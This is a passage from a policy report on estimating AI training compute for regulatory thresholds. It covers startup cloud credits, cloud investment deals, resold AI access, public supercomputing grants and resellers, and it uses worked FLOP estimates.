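A developer's total use may be much larger than the part that is counted. Egan and Heim estimated in 2023 that the total could be two to four times the compute used for the training itself, because developers refine a model over repeated attempts, but they put this in a footnote and gave no data for it. More recent figures partly support the estimate. In *It's All Training*, the total was 2.6 times the hours for the final product. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* attributes only about 1,000 of its original 48,000 chip-hours to failed runs, calibration and pilots, but the whole study consisted of experiments,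 so it has no final run for comparison.

The ratio may be much higher for a whole company. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 imply about ten to one, though they include research for later models. Two to four times is a fair planning assumption for a single model, but not for everything a large lab runs.

The part of cloud usage that counts as training compute is also getting harder to recognize. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* says that pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when lawmakers drafted the AI Act, so a provider could find nearly all of it by looking for one very large job. The Joint Research Centre study estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on stages after pre-training. For the larger Thomson model, which started from an existing model, reinforcement learning took 57% of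 the chip-hours but only 44% of the operations, because utilization was lower. The reinforcement learning total includes 32 chips that only ran other models to judge the outputs. The Commission lets developers leave out the compute for training such judges, but its general rule seems to cover the compute for running them, so *Thomson* was right to include it.

Thomson's total has a larger omission. Its developers built the larger model on Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba, but counted only their own compute. The Commission's annex says that when a developer starts from existing weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the total should include the compute used to produce them. *Thomson* concludes that its models are well below 10^25 FLOP, which is probably still true. The Qwen model uses 17 billion parameters (another word for weights) at a time, so by the rule of thumb explained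 below, the total would reach 10^25 FLOP only if Alibaba had trained it on more than 90 trillion tokens. The largest training set in the Commission's examples has 36 trillion.

### Reporting a range

A provider that has only metered hours should report a range instead of one figure. Suppose its meter shows 12 million H100 chip-hours for a customer. At peak 16-bit speed, those hours could supply at most 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or twice that if the customer trained in 8-bit. At 20% to 60% utilization, the 16-bit range is 8.5 × 10^24 to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the final run used between a quarter and half of the hours, as Egan and Heim's estimate implies, it took between 2.1 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU threshold falls inside that range, so the provider can't tell whether the model crossed it.

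The developer can narrow the range with its job logs and measured utilization. If these show that 6 million of the hours belonged to the run, at 40% utilization, the estimate is 8.5 × 10^24. The Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30%, and expects it to document its assumptions and uncertainties. Adding 30% to this estimate gives 1.1 × 10^25, so even a careful developer could report a total below the threshold for a model that is above it. A regulator should ask for the low and high figures as well as the best estimate, and for the assumption that accounts for most of the difference.

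Developers can also check the result without using chip-hours. For a language model, training compute is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula counts only those. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. The Joint Research Centre study compared this method with the hardware formula on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. It recommends that developers report both figures and use their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. It would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. A cloud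 provider can't run this check because it doesn't know the number of parameters or tokens.

Providers also have to decide when to act while a customer's hours are still adding up. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of a threshold. If a provider sets these assuming 35% utilization and the customer achieves 60%, the first warning comes at 86% of the threshold and the second at 137%, after the customer has passed it. Assuming 60% would avoid this but produce more false alarms. These should be rare, since Egan and Heim expect most customers to end up either far below the threshold or well above it.

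## Counting promotional credits and credits given as investment

Cloud companies use the word "credit" for two different things. They give promotional credits to startups, students and new customers to win their business, usually in fixed amounts and on published conditions. These credits are worth thousands of dollars, or at most hundreds of thousands. Cloud companies also supply computing as part of investments in AI developers, on privately negotiated terms. The best-known of these deals involve billions of dollars' worth of cloud services.

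Usage is metered the same way for promotional credits and credits given as investment, so the conversion from chip-hours to operations is the same. The two differ in how much computing is involved, who knows what it is for, and what an issuer can reasonably check.

### What startup programs offer

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs a startup program called Activate. AWS (2026) describes two tiers. Founders who have no outside investors can get $1,000 in credits, and some get up to $5,000 over time. Startups backed by an approved accelerator, investor or similar organization can get up to $200,000. AI startups that need more can ask their account manager, and AWS publishes no ceiling for those awards.

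According to *free tokens for sale*, a 2026 investigation by the login and identity software company Okta, Google gives AI startups up to $350,000 in credits, and the AI developer Anthropic gives startups between $25,000 and $100,000. Smaller clouds also offer credits. E2E Networks, an Indian company that rents out AI chips, advertises up to ₹10 million (a little over $100,000) in credits on a platform that offers Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips.

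Some credits go to people who don't have a company. Gupta (2026) explains in *Announcing the YC AI Stack* that the startup accelerator Y Combinator gives students who attend its university events over $20,000 in credits for Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds and over $5,000 in credits for AI models.

AWS's eligibility checks assess whether a startup is a promising customer. For the larger tier, the company must have a working website, be less than ten years old, and not have reached its Series B, usually about the third funding round. If it has raised money, the latest round must be less than a year old. The startup's backer supplies an identification code that confirms their connection. In India the backer can be the government, since Startup India's *What is AWS Activate?* offers $5,000 in credits to any startup that the responsible ministry department has recognized. None of these conditions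 concerns what the startup will compute, and the backer often knows the founders better than AWS does.

AWS sets a lifetime limit on credits, which is useful for counting them. A startup that qualifies for a bigger package gets only the difference, so a company that has had $10,000 and now qualifies for $100,000 receives another $90,000. To enforce this, AWS has to recognize a company that applies again, so it already has some means of linking applications, though it does this to protect a marketing budget.

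AWS credits usually expire within one or two years. They offset new charges each month and can't pay for past ones. Some startups never spend their credits, so a list of credits issued is a poor record of computing used.

AWS attaches an approved credit to the recipient's billing account, and its promotional credit terms govern what the recipient may do with it. If a startup passes its credit to someone else, the provider may see only a new person using an existing account. The usage log would still show the correct number of hours, but under the startup's name.

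### How far a credit goes

At the price and utilization in the earlier worked example ($3 per H100 chip-hour, 35% utilization), a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $24 million. The largest advertised startup credit, $350,000, would cover about a seventieth of that cost. The table compares the credit programs with two of the spending commitments that came with investments in Anthropic.

| Credit or commitment | Dollar value | H100 chip-hours at $3 | FLOP at 35% utilization | Compared with 10^25 FLOP |
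|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, self-funded founders | Up to $5,000 | 1,700 | 2.1 × 10^21 | 1/4,800 |
| Y Combinator event, cloud credits | About $20,000 | 6,700 | 8.3 × 10^21 | 1/1,200 |
| AWS, startups with a backer | Up to $200,000 | 67,000 | 8.3 × 10^22 | 1/120 |
| Google, AI startups | Up to $350,000 | 117,000 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 1/70 |
| Anthropic's commitment to Google | At least $3 billion | 1 billion | 1.2 × 10^27 | About 125 times |
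| Anthropic's commitment to Amazon | At least $4 billion | 1.3 billion | 1.7 × 10^27 | About 170 times |

These figures overstate how much training compute the startup programs provide. The $350,000 credit would buy only a hundredth of the run at the $4.50 on-demand price that Nebius charged in October. AWS applies credits automatically to every eligible charge, including storage, databases, networking and technical support, and customers can't reserve them for chips. Startups can also spend AWS credits on ready-made models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta instead of training their own.

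However, startup credits are large enough to reach some lower thresholds. At the assumed prices, the 10^23 FLOP in the European Commission's test for general-purpose models costs about $240,000. A startup could reach that level using only Google's largest credit, and would then have duties under the AI Act. The same credit could have paid for a biological model above the reporting threshold in the revoked Executive Order 14110.

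Any one startup credit poses little threat to a rule that starts at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. To pay for a 10^25 run, someone would need about 70 of Google's largest awards, each with its own application, and would then have to combine the capacity for a single job. The difficulty would mainly be adding up compute across accounts, and the credits would be a minor part of the problem.

### Computing supplied as part of an investment

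*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is the best public account of the large deals. In January 2024, the FTC ordered five companies to provide documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The report uses company documents up to September 2024 and public information up to January 2025.

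| Partnership | Publicly reported investment | Developer's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, leaving out any commitment tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

FTC staff use the term "circular spending" for deals in which a cloud company invests money in a developer, which then spends much of it on the same company's cloud. To a large extent, the cloud company is investing computing rather than cash. Anthropic committed to spend more on Google's cloud than Google reportedly invested in Anthropic.

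A spending commitment isn't strictly a credit, because the developer receives money and spends it on the investor's cloud services. Both companies therefore have a record of the payments, whereas credits involve no payments to trace. The public totals don't show how much of each deal was cash, so a regulator would have to ask for the contract.

If the contract gives only a dollar amount, even that may not be enough to work out how much compute the customer gets. Google publicly offers a discount of about 56% on some AI machines to customers who commit for three years. At that discount, a $3 chip-hour costs $1.32, and $4 billion buys about 3 billion chip-hours instead of 1.3 billion. The FTC found that some discounts for AI partners were significantly larger than certain advertised ones, but the rates are confidential, and it is unclear how they compare with those that other big customers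 negotiate privately. In a blog post about its report, the FTC quoted an internal document in which a cloud company's employee complained that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" with steep discounts.

Not all the money pays for training, and developers could also use it to answer customers' questions, store data or fine-tune existing models. But at $3 per chip-hour, a tenth of Anthropic's $4 billion commitment to Amazon would pay for about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP of training, which is above the American state and European thresholds.

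Different teams in the same company may hold the records of such a deal. The investment team would know the value of the credits and perhaps their purpose, while the cloud team would have the hours used. One of the cloud companies claimed publicly that its investments and cloud contracts were separate and handled by separate teams. The documents suggested to FTC staff, however, that several of the companies saw the two as linked, and one company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment as its first reason for the partnership.

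Usage under these deals is in one respect easier to count than an ordinary customer's, because the investor may know a lot about the developer. At least one partnership gave the cloud company the developer's confidential performance and financial data, and some gave cloud companies access to model specifications and development methods. At least one allowed the companies to place engineers in each other's teams. One cloud company called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" into the future needs of AI infrastructure. Microsoft also built a supercomputer in 2020 for OpenAI's exclusive use, so all the computing hours on it were OpenAI's.

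Unlike an ordinary provider, an investor with access to model specifications might be able to check its hardware-based estimate of training compute against the number of parameters and training tokens. But it also has a financial reason not to report what it finds, because a rule that slows the developer down reduces both the value of the investor's stake and its sales to the developer.

The FTC's totals stop at January 2025, so they are a better guide to how the deals work than to how large they are now. Both developers also rent from several clouds, so no single investor's records would cover everything either developer used.

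For large training runs, then, investment deals matter far more than startup programs. The biggest deals are easy to spot because regulators know OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies train models that plainly fall under the rules. A middle-sized deal could be harder to notice. Suppose a cloud company takes a stake in a little-known startup and pays with $30 million in credits. At the assumed prices, that is enough for about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the startup's accounts might show almost no spending on computing. The FTC's report can't show how common deals of this size are, because the agency chose the three largest partnerships it knew of and warned against assuming that others have the same terms. Its blog post lists the effects of cloud credits among the questions that need more study.

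### What is known about resale

Okta's investigators found more than half a dozen services advertising access to leading AI models on underground forums and messaging platforms, typically for 70% to 90% less than an official subscription. Demand comes partly from the high cost of official access and partly from users in China, who often can't buy access to American models directly.

One service claimed in its advertising that it kept prices low by collecting accounts with free bonus credits, such as the $100 that AWS offers new customers, and sending its customers' requests through them. Customers paid between 5% and 15% of the official price. A configuration mistake by the operators exposed a count of 881 users, 872 of them active. A second service, which also had fewer than 1,000 users, claimed to rely on startup credits. An example in its documentation contained an identifier that pointed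 to Google's cloud, but when Okta tested the service, the responses had no such identifier.

The evidence that credits are the source therefore comes mostly from the sellers' own claims. Okta's researchers thought it "probable" that fraudulent sign-ups were involved in the first case. Kirk (2026), a director of the same Okta team, states as fact in a later summary, *Inside the underground market for AI access*, that such sellers use bots to register accounts and pool the credits. Okta sells products that block fraudulent sign-ups, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, although its researchers did publish the user counts that make these two services look small.

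Cheap access can also come from theft, so a low price is weak evidence that the access comes from credits. Kirk describes criminals who steal login tokens and resell the use of other people's AI accounts. One software architect received a $25,000 bill for usage he hadn't authorized. Another organization's bill reached nearly $1 million, almost three times the largest startup credit, before anyone stopped the misuse.

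In another of Okta's cases, an AI video company with a free trial received over 105,000 automated attempts to register from 251 internet addresses. Kirk says this took place over one month, but the technical report gives dates three years apart, so the rate is uncertain. Okta doesn't report how many of the attempts produced a working account.

The services sell answers from finished models and give customers no chips on which to train one, so none of this amounts to a hidden training run. The sums are also small. If the first service had used up ten $100 credits for each of its 881 users, their face value would have been $881,000, or about a twenty-seventh of the cost of a run at 10^25 FLOP. Resold event credits would also be small by comparison, since it would take about 1,200 of Y Combinator's student packages to pay for such a run.

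The closest link to training is distillation. Okta notes that the operator of such a service can see every request and response that passes through it, and could use them to train a new model. The Commission's rules would generally count the compute used to generate those responses toward the new model. But the responses would have been generated on the model company's hardware under a false name, and the new model's developer would probably be the only party able to connect that compute to the new model.

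### Credits in the January 2024 proposal

American officials considered free computing well before Okta's investigation. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would have required American cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report certain training runs. It has not taken effect, but it contains the clearest official treatment of credits so far.

The proposal defines an IaaS product as one offered to a consumer, "including complimentary or 'trial' offerings", so a provider couldn't have skipped the identity checks just because an account was free. The payment details it would have had to record included a catch-all for other types of payment, which seems to cover credits.

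The definition covers only services on which customers can run software they choose. Access to a finished model through an API, the interface that programs use to send it requests, probably doesn't qualify, because the customer only sends and receives text. The rule would then not cover most of what Okta found for sale, even though credits may have paid for it.

The proposal defined a transaction broadly, as "any transfer of value", and listed investments as one kind. In its second worked example, an American company buys a stake in a foreign company and provides part of the investment as credits for its own computing infrastructure. The American company must report the deal if it "has reason to believe" that the foreign company will use the credits to train a covered model (a large one that could help with cyberattacks).

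In this example, a provider had 15 days to report after the transaction, or after learning that it was covered. With an investment, the transaction is the deal, which may close months before the startup uses any compute. The report would have included the estimated number of operations and the expected start and end dates of training, so a regulator could later have compared the plan with the metered hours. If the startup had developed such plans only after the deal, the deal would have become reportable at that point.

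The example leaves a good deal out:

- It applies only where the recipient is foreign. Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, the largest known cases, are between American companies.
- It depends on what the investor believes about the startup's plans. An investor who asks few questions has less reason to believe anything, though the department could have argued that a company spending tens of millions of dollars must have asked.
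- Like the rest of the draft, it turns on what the finished model could do.

Requiring investors to report any credits above a set number of chip-hours would avoid the last two difficulties. It would also catch many deals unrelated to dangerous models, such as credits for weather forecasting or drug research, so the reporting threshold would have to be high. Even a tenth of the 8 million H100 chip-hours equivalent to the EU threshold is about seven times what the largest startup credit buys.

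### What an issuer can check

A company that gives out credits can check who received the credit, who is using it, whether other accounts belong to the same people, and how many chips the account can run at once. Each check burdens honest startups, which make up nearly all of the recipients.

An issuer can record the startup's legal name, its owners and the backer who vouched for it, and keep these with the usage log. AWS already takes seven to ten business days to decide on an application, so most applicants could tolerate a little more paperwork. Tests of age and funding do more harm because they shut out people with no track record. Hindustan Times' *Ashneer Grover once shut down his pitch with ‘Tu baith jaa yar’* describes Rounak Adhikary, who began building a cloud-based operating system at 19. While still a student, he received grants and credits worth over ₹50 lakh (roughly $60,000)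 through Microsoft's and AWS's founder programs, and Google Cloud later awarded his company $200,000. He could have given his name and those of his co-owners, but a rule requiring an established company would have excluded him.

An issuer of credits can compare the people who log in with the people who applied. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would ask some new users for a government identity document and a live photograph. Okta recommends passkeys, which are login credentials tied to a device, and reports no sign of them in any sign-up fraud it tracks. Okta says they would stop automated mass registration but not a determined person. These methods confirm that a real person opened the account, but not who runs the workload a year later. Startups hire contractors, replace founders and let consultants manage their servers, so a new user is usually innocent. For a small credit, it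 is sensible to ask the account holder about a new user.

Shared bank cards, addresses, devices or email domains may show that several accounts have one owner. Google asks new customers for a payment card even when it gives them free credit, which provides one such link. But honest startups are often linked too. Companies in the same accelerator may share an office, an internet connection and an investor, and students at one university may also be linked. The January 2024 proposal's provisions on suspicious accounts handled this reasonably, by allowing a provider to monitor an account, contact the customer, accept only certain forms of payment, close the account, or decide that no response was needed.

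A chip quota limits how many chips an account can use at once, even if the name on the account is false. For large training runs, it is probably the most useful of the four. A startup that spends a $350,000 credit evenly over 90 days needs about 54 H100s at the assumed price, while a run of 10^25 FLOP over the same period needs about 3,700. An issuer could therefore limit credit-funded accounts to 512 chips without most startups noticing. At 35% utilization, an account using all 512 would take about 21 months to reach 10^25 FLOP.

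Quotas would inconvenience startups that want to use their credit quickly. A company might reasonably want 1,200 chips for four days, at a cost of about $346,000, to train a small model before a product launch. It would have to request an exception and explain why, and it might lose its place in the queue for scarce chips while it waited. The review could be short, since the credit limits total compute to a small fraction of any major threshold. The reviewer needs to find out whether the account will keep running at that size after the credit is gone, and who will pay for it then.

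Identity checks and quotas do little for investment credits. The issuer knows who the recipient is, has probably met the founders, and has agreed to provide the chips, so a quota would only repeat the contract's terms. Investment credits lack a check by someone outside the deal.

The simplest improvement would be for the contract to state the credits in chip-hours of a named chip as well as in dollars. The cloud company would then log the hours used against that total, separate training from other use as far as it could, and keep the record for a regulator to inspect. This would add very little work for either company, because the cloud company has to plan its capacity in chips anyway. The companies might object that the number of chip-hours would reveal their discount, which both treat as confidential. The regulator could keep the discount confidential, as the FTC did when it removed discount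 rates from its published report.

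## Counting research grants and publicly funded computing time

Compute grants are easier to convert into operations than cloud credits, because research programs award hours on a machine instead of dollars. Many programs also publish the lead researcher's name and the size of the award. But their records cover only the computing they awarded, and a model may also have been trained with hours from a company's cloud account.

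### How researchers get computing time

The UK's AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers, follows a typical process, which the national research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), set out in its *AI open access call* (2026). Academics, companies and public bodies could ask for between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. A GPU hour is one hour's use of a GPU, the usual type of AI chip. The call offered about 8 million hours in total. Each application had to name everyone who would use the machine. Applicants review up to five of one another's proposals, and UKRI sorts these into three tiers, with a partial lottery when there aren't enough hours for all the strong applications. Winners have 6 or 12 months to use their hours, under quotas.

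The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body, allocates time on a network of public supercomputers. Small firms can start on a trial allocation within two working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*. Scientists who want to use AI go through technical and peer review, and EuroHPC JU (2025) promises access within a month of the application deadline. For the largest scientific projects, peer review takes six months. The computing time is free, but EuroHPC JU requires users to acknowledge it in their publications and submit a report when the allocation ends.

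The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation, pools computing from public centers and private companies. Users must work through an eligible organization in the United States and log in with an institutional email address. The NAIRR Pilot (2025) publishes each lead researcher's name and affiliation, along with the project's abstract and the resources it received. According to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, reports are a few paragraphs long after one month and six months, and three pages long at the end.

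Companies donate some of NAIRR's computing. NSF announced that Voltage Park, a cloud company, would give one million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Voltage Park can meter those hours, but NAIRR chooses who uses them.

### The largest awards in operations

Many supercomputing centers award computing time in node-hours, not chip-hours. A node is one server, usually with several AI chips. EuroHPC JU's *EuroLingua GPT* records an award of 2.2 million node-hours on MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona, to a project building a language model for Europe. AI Sweden's *EuroLingua-GPT* lists the same award as 8.8 million H100 hours. Each node therefore has four chips, and confusing the two units would make an estimate wrong by a factor of four.

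The table converts four of the largest published amounts, using an H100's peak speed and 35% utilization as before. Isambard-AI's chips are about as fast as an H100.

| Award | Published amount | FLOP | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage Park's whole donation to NAIRR | 1 million H100 hours | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1/8 | 1/80 |
| Largest request in the UK call | 1.4 million GPU hours | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1/6 | 1/57 |
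| EuroLingua-GPT | 8.8 million H100 hours | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 times | 1/9 |
| OpenEuroLLM | Over 10 million GPU hours on four machines | 3.9 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 | 0.4 to 1.2 times | 1/25 to 1/8 |

The estimate for OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open language models, is a range because the project used a mix of machines and OpenEuroLLM (2025) doesn't report how the hours were split between them. The low figure assumes that all the hours were on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer whose older chips peak at about a third of an H100's speed, and the high figure assumes H100-class chips throughout.

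Both European awards could therefore reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if nearly all the hours went into one model, which is unlikely. EuroLingua's plan included a 180-billion-parameter model as well as experiments on data quality and on how performance changes with model size. By the parameter formula, the 180-billion-parameter model would need about 9.3 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. The award record describes the team's plan but doesn't give the number of tokens it used. OpenEuroLLM described its work mainly as preparation for later flagship models, including experiments on smaller models, which the Commission lets developers leave out of the count.

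A more recent award is harder to convert to FLOP. In June 2026, the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, won a competition to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year (EuroHPC JU, 2026). A run of 10^25 FLOP would keep about 920 H100s busy all year, so the prize could cover one if EuroHPC's machines together equal about 37,000 H100s. The largest of its AI supercomputers are planned to have around 25,000 advanced processors each, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), so two of them might be enough. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, EuroHPC's machines would have to equal about 370,000 H100s. EUROPA's model could therefore cross the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and remain far below the American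 thresholds of 10^26.

Most grants are far smaller. EuroHPC JU (2026) counts about 145 million node-hours awarded to 2,334 projects since December 2021, an average of 62,000 each. The average grant would be about 3 × 10^23 FLOP if every node had four H100s, but many do not. A large award may have nothing to do with AI. The US Department of Energy's INCITE program gave a particle physics project 2 million node-hours in 2026 on Aurora, a supercomputer in Illinois, and another million on a second machine.

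### When a university holds the grant and a company trains the model

The AI Act's duties fall on whoever puts a model on the market under their own name, regardless of who holds the grant or whether the model is free. Under the Commission's guidelines, the coordinator of a consortium is usually the responsible party, though this can vary by case. Domyn is therefore probably responsible for EUROPA's model, even though EuroHPC supplies the computing hours awarded as the prize.

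Many partnerships are less clear. INCITE (2026) lists a project led by Jean-Philip Piquemal of Sorbonne University, with co-investigators from the university and from a company, Qubit Pharmaceuticals. The project has 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora to simulate how drugs interact with RNA and DNA and to train a specialized model on the results. Aurora has six AI chips per node, so this is 7.8 million chip-hours, or just under 10^25 FLOP if the chips matched an H100 and did nothing but training. Much of the time will go to simulation, and a model that only predicts molecular behavior is probably not general-purpose under EU law. The public record gives each investigator's employer, but not who will run the training or own the model.

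The American state laws have a gap when partners split the training of a model. Suppose a university did the hypothetical startup's 7 × 10^25 operations of pre-training on a public machine, and an independent company did the 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning on its own cloud account. Training the finished model would have taken more than 10^26 operations, but neither partner would have used that many. A regulator might argue that they acted together, but the definitions don't clearly make either one a frontier developer. EU law avoids this problem because it counts all the compute used to train a model, whoever used it, including the compute behind any weights the developer started from.

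Academic exemptions help such a partnership less than it might expect. The AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. EuroLingua's partners were research organizations, but they wanted "a broad range of commercial and non-commercial players" to use their model, and releasing it for that purpose would probably end the exemption. Public funding often pushes projects toward release. NAIRR expects teams to make their results public. In an earlier EU competition, four startups shared 8 million GPU hours. According to LUMI, the Finnish supercomputer that provided some of those hours, the winners had to either publish their findings or release their models for noncommercial use. A team that published only its findings would not have put a model on the market.

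New York exempts academic research at the state's universities, so the exemption depends on both the institution and the activity. A company that sells the resulting model is not a university and would be unwise to rely on its university partner's exemption. California's definition of a frontier developer has no exception for universities.

### Whether a national facility is a cloud provider

This question matters for rules that make suppliers check their customers, but not for the EU and state laws, which put the duty on developers. The best available text for a supplier rule is the U.S. Department of Commerce's January 2024 proposal on cloud customers.

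The proposal defined a provider as any "United States person" that offers IaaS products and did not require a profit motive, so a university computing center could fit. The requirement that customers can run software they choose, including operating systems, is harder to meet, because supercomputer users normally submit programs to a shared queue and can't change the operating system. The proposal also described an account as a "formal business relationship", which fits a research grant poorly. A center could reasonably have argued that the proposal covered it or that it didn't.

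Under the proposal, the customer was whoever signed the contract for the account. For a grant, that might be the researcher, the university, or the grant body if it obtained the hours from a commercial cloud. NAIRR acts much like a reseller when it passes on Voltage Park's donated hours, because the proposal's definition of a reseller required offering the service to someone else but not charging for it.

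The identity checks would also have missed many research partnerships. If a customer and all its beneficial owners were American, the rest of the rule would not have applied to its account. An American university could therefore have held the account and let a foreign company's staff run the jobs. A French university applying directly would have been a foreign customer. A future rule should state whether it covers public computing centers, because the old definitions don't make this clear.

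Public and commercial machines are also becoming harder to tell apart. In July 2026, EuroHPC JU began looking for consortia to build and run AI Gigafactories, sites with more than 100,000 advanced processors each (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). EuroHPC JU and national governments will buy computing time there for public and private users. If the processors matched H100s, a whole site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days. The operator would hold the usage log, and its customer for the publicly funded hours would be a grant body.

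### How much grants matter to the count

Legally, grant hours and commercial hours add up when they go into the same model. In practice, the grant program and the cloud company each have only part of the total, and only the developer has all of it. Domyn, for example, will use EuroHPC's machines for EUROPA and is also building its own AI supercomputer with Nvidia and the United Arab Emirates (Domyn, 2026). If it used both for one model, EuroHPC's records would understate the total even if nobody had hidden anything.

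There are good reasons to consider grants a minor risk. An applicant who wanted to conceal a large training run would have to describe it to reviewers, name the users and, in many programs, appear on a public list. Grants also provide limited compute. The UK call's entire budget of 8 million hours would cover roughly one run at 10^25 FLOP. Companies also had to pay part of the project's costs. For a small firm doing industrial research, compute could make up at most 70% of those costs, so if 1.4 million hours were worth $4.2 million, the firm would need a project costing at least $6 million.

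These safeguards are less useful for adding up compute. Reviewers judge scientific quality, and nothing in the UK's published criteria asks them to estimate a model's total compute. Governments are also giving companies more computing time, with less delay. Sovereign AI, the British government's program for AI startups, offers each one up to a million GPU hours. Its *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that the program received over 200 applications for more than 67 million hours in three months, and that it doubled the supply. EuroHPC JU says its access for startups has "minimal administrative overhead".

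Grants therefore look like a poor way to deliberately evade a compute rule at 10^26, where even the largest awards cover only a small part of a run. An honest undercount near 10^25 is a more realistic concern, particularly in Europe. These programs publish awards but not violations, so their records can't show whether anyone has used a grant for evasion.

### What a grant body can require

Because grant bodies give computing time away, they can set conditions that a commercial provider might hesitate to impose. Many already require applicants to declare a purpose. Under Isambard's *Access Terms*, users may run only the project they described. A grant body could also ask whether anyone plans to release the model, and under whose name. The answer would identify the likely developer before training starts.

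Ownership checks vary more. The competition that EUROPA won accepted only companies established and controlled in the EU, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026). Public award lists generally name a partner's employer but not the employer's owners. For company partners, a grant body could use the Commerce Department's proposed definition of a beneficial owner as anyone with substantial control or at least 25% ownership. Universities rarely have such owners and could skip the question.

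The people who use an allocation may change after the award. On ACCESS, a program that allocates time on American research computers, co-investigators and managers can add users to a project, so the list that reviewers saw may be out of date. Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities, has stricter terms. The lead researcher must certify every user, and users can't share accounts or log in from certain countries.

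The grant body needs the operator's meter readings to measure usage, because the award overstates it when a team leaves hours unused. A project may run for a year, so a final report can come too late for the EU's two-week notification deadline. The operator could instead send the lead researcher a monthly usage total, with the chip model and an estimate in FLOP.

Cumulative compute is the most important missing item. UKRI already asks business applicants for their project costs and past subsidies, so it could also ask, without much added burden, how much computing from other sources has gone or will go into the same model, including the computing used to train any existing weights. Limiting the question to awards above about 800,000 H100 hours, or 10^24 FLOP, would cover the EuroLingua and OpenEuroLLM awards and the largest British requests, and exempt almost everyone else. The grant body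 would have to rely on the applicant's figures for commercial hours, though it could ask for a usage statement from the cloud company and keep it confidential.

Grant bodies can also enforce their terms. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use* policy allows the organizations that grant access and those that run the machines to suspend or end it. Research groups that depend on public supercomputers have a reason to answer accurately because they will need to apply again.

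## Identifying the end user behind a reseller

A grant body usually knows who applied for its computing time and who will use it. But when a developer obtains compute through a reseller, the cloud provider may have only the reseller's name, and identifying the end user then depends on the reseller's records. The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal is the most detailed American attempt so far to make resellers keep those records, and the industry opposed most of it.

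### Kinds of intermediary

An authorized distributor sells a cloud provider's services under a partner agreement. Its customers usually have their own accounts on the provider's platform, so the provider can meter each customer separately even if it sends the distributor a single bill. The distributor has the customer's contract, address and payment details but little reason to know what the customer computes.

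A managed-service firm runs systems for its clients. Its staff log in as administrators and choose the machines, so the firm may know more about the workload than any other supplier. But the account is often in the firm's name, and one account may serve several clients.

Some companies lease a whole cluster of AI chips and re-lease parts of it. These resellers have few customers and large contracts, so they tend to know each customer well, at least commercially. The data center's owner may see only one customer, particularly if the reseller runs the software that divides up the chips.

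Rental marketplaces connect people who have spare chips with people who want to rent them, often by the hour. A marketplace may have only a renter's email address and payment method, and the chips' owner may know only that a job ran. Marketplaces are poorly suited to the largest training runs, which need thousands of chips on one fast network.

The partner agreement determines how much of this information goes back to the cloud provider. It can require the reseller to name every end customer, or only to pay the total bill. In the first case the provider can match each usage log to a customer, though it relies on the reseller to supply the right name. In the second, the provider could report five million chip-hours without knowing whether one company or a thousand had used them. Resellers have a commercial reason to prefer the second arrangement, because a provider with their customer list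 could sell to those customers directly. If the law set a minimum for what resellers must report, the two parties could not negotiate it away.

### What the January 2024 proposal required

The proposal grew out of Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, to address foreign hackers who rent American servers. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, according to the notice reproduced on Justia (2024). The department combined these checks with the reports on AI training that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had called for.

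In its proposal, the U.S. Department of Commerce treated whoever signed the contract as the customer, so a provider's customer would have been the reseller, and the reseller's customer would have been whoever signed the next contract. An American reseller would have counted as a provider and had to check its own customers, though it could have adopted its supplier's customer identification program. American suppliers would have had to make sure that each of their foreign resellers kept a written program of the same standard.

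Under such a program, the supplier first had to determine whether a new customer and all its beneficial owners (individuals with substantial control or at least a 25% stake) were "U.S. persons". From foreign customers and foreign owners, the supplier had to collect:

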